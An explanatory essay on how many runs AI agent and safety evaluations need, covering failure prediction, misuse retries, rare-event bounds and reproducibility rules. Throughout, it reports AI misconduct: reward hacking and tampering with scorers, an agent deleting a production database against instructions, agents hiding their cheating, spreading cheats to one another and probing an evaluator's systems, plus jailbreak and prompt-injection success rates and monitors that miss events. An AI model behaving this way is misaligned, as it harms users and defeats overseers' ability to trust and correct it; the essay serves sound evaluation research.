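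Five runs are also too few to show that an agent can never solve a task, since an agent with $p = 0.2$ on a task fails five times in a row 33% of the time. Some of the repeated failures may be correct patches that faulty tests rejected, a known problem with this benchmark. The published totals imply that GPT-5 had mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 tasks, which contradicts the paper's statement that almost all tasks give the same result five times. Even if the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for the share of tasks that GPT-5 fails all five times would run from about 25% to 51%.

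Another test in the same paper used even less data. Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs. Each model made 50 runs, but on only ten tasks. If outcomes cluster with an intraclass correlation of 0.75, those 50 runs contain about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. That is too little to reliably estimate how often agents make needless changes, but the result justifies a larger test.

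### Can anyone tell which run will fail?

Relying on a single run would be less risky if users had some warning of failure. Whether they can get one depends on whether they want to identify hard tasks or bad runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once.

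A predictor that gives every run its task's overall success rate has an AUC of 0.9 across all 20 runs. AUC here is the chance that the predictor rates a successful run above a failed one, with ties counting half. Within each task, every run gets the same rating, so the AUC is only 0.5. A predictor can therefore score well on a whole benchmark without distinguishing failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

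Predictors that use the run itself do little better at first. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several methods, including counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained for the purpose, but could not distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task 20,000 tokens into a run. The AUC within tasks was about 0.50. By that point, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had already executed a test command, so a lack of activity doesn't explain the result. For that agent, the AUC rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still going by then.

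Failures of weaker agents are easier to recognise. For three Llama 3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a within-task AUC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. Even 0.65 is far below the roughly 0.84 at which they estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile. Restarting doubtful runs doesn't help either. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated 56 restart policies with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, and found that letting every run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than any of them.

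Asking the model for its own estimate doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Another instance of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reviewing the patch.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after review | AUC before the attempt | AUC after review |
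|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated successes from failures, even though these AUCs compare different tasks, which should be easier than comparing runs of one task. Reviewing the finished patch didn't improve the separation, and the apparent decline is within the margin of error. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the true rates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about equally for good and bad patches. A user could have achieved more by rescaling the original estimates.

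These models date from late 2025. Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence of newer models matches their average success rate more closely, but that their ability to tell which tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA. Users need that ability to choose which results to check. If an agent reports 70% confidence for every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user find the wrong results.

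### Reliability and autonomy

Variance between runs is a greater risk when nobody reviews an agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person, who reviews the output first, from agents whose output takes effect directly. They argue that human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their inconsistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without review.

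Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and makes 100 mistakes. If a reviewer catches 80 of them, 20 take effect. Without the reviewer, the agent would need a 98% success rate to do as well. Predictable failures reduce the reviewer's work. If the mistakes all fall within a recognisable fifth of the tasks, the reviewer can check 200 results instead of 1,000.

More autonomy also means that more things have to work. Pan and colleagues count an agent's memory, permissions and tool use as part of its reliability, along with its final answer. If a coding assistant only suggests a bad database command, someone can still reject it. Replit's AI assistant, which could execute commands itself, deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. Later runs cannot make up for such an action, even if the agent would behave correctly in most of them.

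Pan and colleagues therefore count stopping or asking a person as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. This could make a less accurate agent safe to leave alone if it stops in the right cases. The confidence estimates on SWE-bench Pro were too poor to identify those cases. Until agents can identify their own doubtful results, approval has to depend on the damage an action could do, with a person approving any command that cannot be undone.

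## How many runs a safety evaluation needs

Anyone deciding which commands need a person's approval has to know what damage an agent could do and how often it would do it. Evaluators measure these separately. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity evaluation tests how often it does something unwanted without being made to. In one test in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the evaluation group Apollo Research instructed o3 to sabotage another model, and o3 was able to. The result is evidence that o3 is capable of sabotage, but it doesn't show how often o3 would sabotage anything without such an instruction.

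The average success rate is often the wrong thing to measure in a safety evaluation, because someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one success, and a rare action can do serious harm even if almost every run is harmless.

### One success may be enough

Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of writing a program that breaks into a certain system. A single test run fails 98% of the time, so one failure is only weak evidence that the model can't do it. A person who makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a working program has an 87% chance of success (pass@100). An evaluator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

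The same arithmetic gives the number of failed runs that would rule out a threat. Suppose an attacker can afford $k$ attempts, and the evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of success is below some limit $L$. If that chance were exactly $L$, then $k$ failures in a row would have probability $1-L$, and $n$ failures in a row would have probability $(1-L)^{n/k}$. Setting this to 5% gives

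$$n = k \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-L)}$$

If an attacker has 100 attempts, the evaluator needs about 430 runs, all of them failed attacks, to bring the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success down to 50%, and about 2,840 to bring it down to 10%. If the evaluator makes only as many attempts as the attacker and they all fail, the attacker's chance could still be as high as 95%.

OpenAI's system card also shows how the average can differ from what a model achieves with several tries. The security company Pattern Labs tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges of three types. The model solved 23, or 64%, but its average success rate was 51% on one type and 29% on the other two, so it must have solved some challenges in only some of its attempts. It solved none of the four hard challenges, a result that is hard to interpret because OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts at them.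 Ten failures at a challenge would be compatible with a success probability of 25%, while 300 failures would be compatible with at most 1%.

Extra runs also don't help if the model is deliberately hiding its abilities. METR looked for signs of this in o3 and noticed none, but according to OpenAI's summary, such behaviour wouldn't necessarily be visible in the model's outputs.

### How evaluators choose k

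The right $k$ depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can make thousands of attempts on a private copy, while someone attacking a live network may alert its defenders with the first failure.

Published results use different numbers of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4% chance that the safeguards fail in one attempt for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For that test, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an attack success rate of 94.3% for 15 attempts against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If this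 means at least one success in 15 independent attempts, the average success rate for a single attempt is at least 17%. Reports of such rates therefore have to state the number of attempts.

Real attackers also differ in skill, which limits the retry formula's usefulness. In Gray Swan's public competitions, where people try to break models' safeguards, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. If every attempt had that chance, about 106 attempts would give anyone a 95% chance of at least one success. The 4,508 participants averaged over 1,200 attempts each, yet only 26% ever succeeded. Some people probably made just a few attempts, but the low success rate among participants also suggests that a skilled minority found most of the successes. Applying the formula to the average rate would overstate a typical person's chance of success and understate an expert's.

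A large $k$ is unrealistic for steps of an attack that can't be repeated, but an attack rarely consists only of such steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. With one try at each step, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the attacker can rehearse the first two steps offline with ten tries each, but gets only one try at the last, the attack succeeds almost 50% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose $k$ separately for each step, and use $k = 1$ only where a failure would end the attack or where nobody could recognise a success.

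Another option is to report results for a range of budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in June 2026 that models' scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity changed with the number of tokens and attempts allowed, according to flyingpenguin's critical blog post about evaluation, *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*. For budgets too large to test, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the result from far fewer samples and taking more of them from harder problems. The paper reports that the standard ways of fitting curves for such predictions have statistical flaws that make the predictions worse, especially when data are scarce.

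### When no run shows the behaviour

A propensity evaluation has to find behaviour that most runs don't contain. The flight-delay agents, for example, broke the data rules in ten of 312 runs, so a sample of only ten runs would have had a 72% chance of containing no violation. Finding rarer behaviour takes many more runs.

| True rate | Chance of appearing in 100 runs | Chance of appearing in 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Expected events in a million runs |
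|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million | 1 |

The pattern in the fourth column is known as the rule of three. If a behaviour has probability $q$ in each run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance is 5%. For small $q$, $(1-q)^n$ is close to $e^{-qn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so

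$$q_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an event never occurs in $n$ runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$, or about 3% for 100 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. This approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples, giving 30% for ten runs when the exact bound is 26%. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ if the event occurs once and about $6.3/n$ if it occurs twice.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every event. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model read the full trajectories from the institute's hacking tasks and flagged any that went outside the rules. Every model examined had attempted to cheat in some runs. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models wasn't a reliable alternative, because their answers didn't consistently disclose what they had done. If a monitor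 catches a share $s$ of events, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. With a monitor that catches half of them, 3,000 runs without an alarm only support a bound of 0.2%.

At the 426,000 tokens per run that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded, 3,000 runs would take about 1.3 billion tokens. Showing that a rare behaviour has become rarer takes even more runs. If new training halves a rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold. With 3,000 runs of each, the old version would produce three events on average and the new one 1.5.

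### Rates depend on the scenarios

In 2025 METR tested o3 for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task so that the automatic scorer accepts the result. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 did this in roughly 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, METR detected successful tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some cases o3 replaced the timing function so that it recorded an implausibly short time. If the chance of cheating had been 1% on every task, the probability of five or more cases in 24 attempts would have been about 4 in a million. The cheating was concentrated on certain tasks, so the overall rate would have been different with another mix of tasks.

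Later results vary even more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Cheating that often also makes capability evaluations unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the length of task the model can complete half of the time ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. More runs wouldn't narrow this range, because it depends on what counts as a success.

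In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

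GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise, but the order among the models with the lowest rates is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, may be no worse than Astra, whose 0.8% could come from cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and in none of the other 24 scenarios.

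As with benchmark tasks, more runs of the same 25 scenarios would add little information about other scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in 5% of all situations and never in the rest. Then 25 randomly chosen scenarios have a 28% chance of including none of those situations. If they include none, an evaluator could run each scenario 40 times, see no cheating in 1,000 runs, and get an upper bound of 0.3% from the rule of three, although the true rate is 5%. Treating each scenario as one observation gives an upper bound of about 11%, which covers the true rate.

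Most cases lie between these extremes. If runs of the same scenario have an intraclass correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs of each of $M$ scenarios contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nM}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a $\rho$ of 0.75, similar to what Srinivasan and colleagues found for success and failure on coding tasks, five runs of each of 25 scenarios are worth about 31 independent runs, and 100 runs of each are worth about 33. However many runs the evaluator makes, the number can't exceed $M/\rho$.

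Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Twenty-five scenarios can provide that much information about similar situations only if $\rho$ is below about 0.18. Either cheating depends much less on the scenario than success on coding tasks does, or the interval applies only to these 25 scenarios. METR's graphics-processor task makes the second explanation more likely.

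### From a rate to a number of events

A small rate can still mean many events once a model is in wide use. If agents make a million runs a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 events a day. After 3,000 test runs without an event, a developer can't rule out that rate. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take 3 million runs without an event, or about 1.3 trillion tokens at the same number of tokens per run. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), even a failure with a probability of one in a billion could occur many times if more than a billion people ran agents continuously.

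This multiplication needs a rate that also holds in deployment, and it may not hold if agents can learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after they had seen a teammate cheat. When they saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured in isolated runs would badly underestimate the amount of cheating in such a network. The 256 agents also can't count as 256 independent observations, because one early cheat can affect many of them.

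### Refusals that flip between runs

Many safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, typically by sending each request once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

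Depending on the model, the judgement varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests. When only the seed changed, the judgement varied for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The changes at temperature 0 came from rounding and from the judge. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0, because the five responses to each of those requests were identical.

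Some of the instability comes from borderline answers. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by topic. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, requests about copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. The results therefore don't show that refusals are as unreliable for the most dangerous requests as for others.

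Larsen recommends at least three samples per request because, for Llama, the majority verdict of three samples agreed with the majority verdict of all 20 about 95% of the time. This rule is reasonable for labelling a model's usual response, but not for a safety evaluation in which even one harmful answer is unacceptable. One request in the study received ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. Refusal was the most common verdict, and a random sample of three of those 20 responses has a 60% chance of containing no full answer.

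The study's own estimate of the risk from retries is more useful. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full answer, the median expected number of tries before the first full answer was two. This leaves out requests with compliance rates too low to show up in the sample. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 responses will comply, and the request would look completely safe.

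### What a test at temperature 0 can miss

At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely token, so a less likely kind of response may never appear. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies with a harmful request, with probabilities of 97% and 3% at temperature 1. Users at temperature 1 will get a harmful answer about three times in 100. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, and the rate falls to about 0.1%. At temperature 0, apart from occasional rounding effects, the rate is zero however many runs are done. Testing at temperature 0 can also overstate the risk, because a model that complies 60% of the time at temperature 1 will always comply at temperature 0.

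Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 0 matched the majority of five responses at the same temperature 98.7% of the time. This shows only that the test is repeatable. For the same model, 5.1% of requests had mixed results at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.0. But a higher temperature doesn't always make a model less safe on average. Across the four models, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, possibly because some responses were less coherent.

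The evaluator should test at the temperature that users will have. If users can choose the temperature, an attacker can too, so the test should cover the range available to them. The newest Claude models accept only a temperature of 1.0, so an evaluator can't test them at 0.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the risk of a behaviour they have never seen, because a response that doesn't contain it can still carry information about how likely it was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour. A request that a model refuses 99 times out of 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, although a single test would probably show a refusal.

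Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In powers of ten, these are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the exponent halves when $n$ grows tenfold. The forecast is then $10^{-1}$, or 10%, for the worst query in 10,000, and $10^{-0.5}$, or 32%, for the worst in 100,000.

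The researchers tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used sets of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

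The method also worked on a test of propensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions, and the researchers forecast the highest chance that it would choose an option such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. The average logarithmic error was only 0.06. However, multiple-choice answers may not match what an agent would do during a long task.

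All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people find new uses for models. With only ten points to fit, a forecast can also change a lot from one test set to another. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. The line can be extended to billions of queries, but nobody has checked forecasts at that scale.

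Other methods make rare events more frequent and then correct for the change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that fails more often and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails in 20% of its responses, and each failure is 20,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 0.2/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. A few hundred samples could then replace the several hundred thousand otherwise needed. But if the original model can fail in ways that the altered one almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low.

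A deliberate search can show that a failure is possible, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure doesn't reveal its probability, and Jones and colleagues note that a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries to find prompts that cause extreme behaviour while keeping track of how probable those prompts are. The paper tests this method on 12 models, with excessive use of computing resources as the behaviour.

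These methods are harder to apply to coding agents. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a specific short answer in one pass through the model. An agent can delete the wrong files in many ways, each involving thousands of tokens and tool results, so the evaluator has to estimate the probability from complete runs. With a hundred runs of a scenario, the evaluator usually can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from zero. The evaluator can save some runs by stopping early on scenarios that are unlikely to be among the worst.

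No forecast covers situations that the test scenarios don't represent. AISI's most striking case of cheating came from a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made unsolvable. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A forecast based on correctly configured tasks would probably have missed this.

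## What it takes for a safety evaluation to be reproducible

Anyone who acts on a measured rate of misbehaviour needs to know whether another test would give a similar result. Researchers use "reproducible" to mean at least three things. Replay means repeating a run and getting the same output, token for token. Statistical replication means getting a compatible rate from a new set of runs with the same agent, tasks and settings. Independent replication means another team reaches the same conclusion with its own set-up.

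| | What changes | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | nothing, not even the random draws | the transcript is genuine and the record of the set-up is complete |
| Statistical replication | the random draws | the rate was not an accident of one set of runs |
| Independent replication | the team, tasks, scaffold and grading | the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's choices |

### A perfect replay of a wrong result

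Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent deletes files outside its project folder. The evaluator makes 100 runs in a deterministic mode, sees no deletions and reports an upper bound of 3% on the deletion rate, by the rule of three. An auditor replays all 100 runs and gets exactly the same text. But the evaluator had left the seed at its default value, so the 100 runs were copies of a single run. When the auditor attempts a statistical replication with 100 different seeds, the agent deletes files in 20 runs (95% interval about 13% to 29%), so the original result fails to replicate.

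A hosted model that samples at random will write different text in every run, yet two batches of 1,000 runs can both show misbehaviour in about 10% of runs.

For rare behaviour, a successful statistical replication may be weak evidence. If an agent misbehaves in 3 of 400 runs, a second batch of 400 could contain anywhere from 0 to 11 cases without differing significantly from the first. Pooling the two batches into one estimate from 800 runs is more useful than declaring that they agree.

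New runs also repeat any flaw in the set-up. If a monitor detects only the standard delete command, it will miss files that the agent deletes with a Python script, and the measured rate will be too low in every new batch. A second team with its own monitor might notice the error. But when two teams get different results, they may not know why, because so much differs between their tests. They can find out by swapping one part at a time, for example by running the first team's tasks with the second team's monitor.

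### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act contains the binding rules. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply with them, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a voluntary tool. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the Act's rules for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

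In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues commits companies that sign it to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". This includes reproducibility, which the chapter defines as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. "Consistent" presumably means compatible rather than identical, so the definition is closest to statistical replication. A company can show reproducibility by having an independent third party successfully reproduce the results, or by giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation. The second option lets a company meet the standard without anyone having repeated the test.

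The chapter lists large enough samples, statistical power and "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions" only as examples of how a company might show its results are accurate. It sets no minimum number of runs. The quick tests companies do during development don't have to meet the standard.

A company must give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but are unlikely to include rare behaviour. If 3 of 400 transcripts contain a deletion, a random sample of five has less than a 4% chance of including any of them. The chapter partly makes up for this by also requiring companies to submit any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and by letting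 the AI Office ask for a larger sample.

Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The public also gets less information than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

### Guidance from NIST and the international network

The American guidance is voluntary and still a draft. NIST announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's list of AI news in early December 2026 included no final version. A newer draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to evaluate how much AI improves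 people's ability to carry out tasks ("SI" is short for super intelligence) and is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

NIST's initial public draft of AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and treats the number of trials per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton researchers that draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, calls for repeated runs to be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". It also asks evaluators to report how much results vary on each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

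This would make unreliable agents easier to recognise, but a general requirement for repeated runs isn't enough for a safety evaluation. The researchers' own studies use five runs per task, which can show that an agent is inconsistent but have only about a 5% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs. The number of runs has to depend on the rate the evaluator needs to rule out.

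A third set of recommendations comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, cooperate on AI testing. The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is advice for outside evaluators and imposes no legal duties.

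The Network's guidance tells evaluators to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation", and to report results with standard errors or intervals. It also warns that outputs vary even at temperature 0. Its scope excludes agentic evaluations, propensity evaluations and attacks on safeguards, so a test of how often a coding agent deletes files is excluded as both an agentic and a propensity evaluation. The Network notes, however, that many of its practices also apply to agents. It refers readers to other guidance, including the NIST draft and METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, on the reliability of agents and the design of their scaffolds and isolated test environments.

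### What to record, and why

Published results often fall short of these recommendations. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that reports of model performance often lack key details needed to judge whether a measurement is valid, and that some omit error bars. A report's contents should depend on how readers may want to use it.

Someone who wants to repeat the runs needs to know everything that could change the agent's behaviour. That includes the exact model version, the dates, and the provider, because two providers can serve the same model differently. It also includes the scaffold's code and prompts, the temperature and effort settings, and the limits on time, memory and network access. The Network recommends recording the commit hash (a code that identifies an exact version of a program) and whether the model's safeguards were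 on.

To interpret a misbehavior rate, readers need the tasks, the number of runs per task and the outcome of every run. A result of 3 in 400 could mean that all three cases came from one task or that each came from a different task. Readers also need to know about any runs the evaluator left out. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, an evaluator who makes five batches of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could mislead readers by publishing only that one.

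Preregistration guards against such selection. The evaluator writes down the experiments, the number of runs and the rules for exclusions before testing the model. The Network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. Similarly, if an evaluator in a propensity evaluation rewrites a scenario until the agent misbehaves, the published rate should come from new runs, because the runs used to choose the scenario tend to overstate the rate.

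An evaluation report should state whether each interval covers only the tasks tested or also similar ones, a distinction that the statistical models in NIST AI 800-3 allow.

Transcripts let other people check the grading without paying for new runs. The Princeton researchers had a language model check customer-service transcripts against a set of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the agents. The final scores couldn't have shown this. Transcripts can also show that a model mentioned being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If another model does the grading, the evaluator should save the grader's transcripts too.

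### A report on 3 cases in 400 runs

A short report on a hypothetical test might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the agent delete files outside its project folder during routine clean-up? |
| Model | exact version name, through the developer's API, 2 to 6 November 2026, safeguards on |
| Scaffold | version 2.4, with commit hash, prompt and list of tools |
| Sampling | temperature 1.0, high effort, no seed available |
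| Resources | 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 16 GB limit, two hours, no network access |
| Tasks | 20 clean-up tasks, of which 15 are public and 5 private |
| Runs | 20 completed runs per task, a number chosen in advance |
| Exclusions | 12 further runs, in which the model's server stopped responding; no deletions up to that point |
| Outcomes | deletions in 3 of 400 runs, all on task 7, where the disk is nearly full; file with the result of every run |
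| Rate | 0.75%, 95% interval 0.15% to 2.2%, for these 20 tasks |
| Detection | a model read all 400 transcripts and flagged 9; people confirmed 3 of these and found no deletions in a random 50 of the other 391 |
| Transcripts | public for 15 tasks, available to auditors for the other 5 |

The average of 0.75% leaves out most of the useful information. On task 7 the agent deleted files in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%, with an interval of 3% to 38%. On the other 19 tasks it deleted files in none of 380 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8%. People whose disks are often nearly full may therefore face a much higher risk than the average, and the developer knows to look for the cause in task 7.

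The report supports only a rough estimate for other clean-up tasks. One of its 20 tasks produced any deletions. If those 20 are a random sample of such work, the share of clean-up tasks that would produce at least one deletion in 20 runs could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

Even a few exclusions could matter. If the agent would have deleted files in all 12 interrupted runs, the rate would be 15 in 412, or 3.6%. That is unlikely, but readers can consider it only because the report discloses those runs.

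Detection is the weakest part. A check of 50 of the 391 unflagged transcripts found no deletions, but at 95% confidence, up to about 21 cases could still have been missed. Together with the three known cases, that would be 24 in 400, or 6%, well above the interval's upper limit of 2.2%. More runs wouldn't fix this. The evaluator could read the remaining 341 transcripts or, better, have a program compare the files on the disk before and after each run.

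### When outsiders can't repeat the test

Even with a complete report, evaluators may be unable to test the same model again, because a provider can withdraw it or change how it runs. The Network warns that software bugs, changed settings or quantisation (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits) may degrade a model's performance. It advises evaluators to compare a small set of results with published scores before the main test, and to investigate large differences. This check can reveal a badly configured model, but not a change that triples the rate of a rare behaviour from 0.75% to 2.25%.

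Once a company withdraws a model, people can still check the grading of old transcripts but can't make new runs. The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to keep their evaluation documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but it doesn't require them to keep the model itself accessible. A company could keep the tested version available to auditors for a fixed period, though storing and protecting it would cost money.

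A model's results on published tasks mean little if its developers have trained it on them, so the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private, but other teams then can't repeat the test. Some transcripts are also too dangerous to publish, such as those that contain working attacks. An evaluator can publish some of the tasks and share the rest with a regulator or a second evaluator. Testing a hosted model sends the private tasks to its developer, but under the EU Code, companies may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission.

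Reproducing an evaluation is also expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 426,000 tokens per run. At that rate, the 400 runs in the example would use about 170 million tokens, and a full replication would use the same number again. The Network does not say which of its practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. Keeping complete records is the obvious choice, because it costs little compared with the runs and nobody can recreate the records later.

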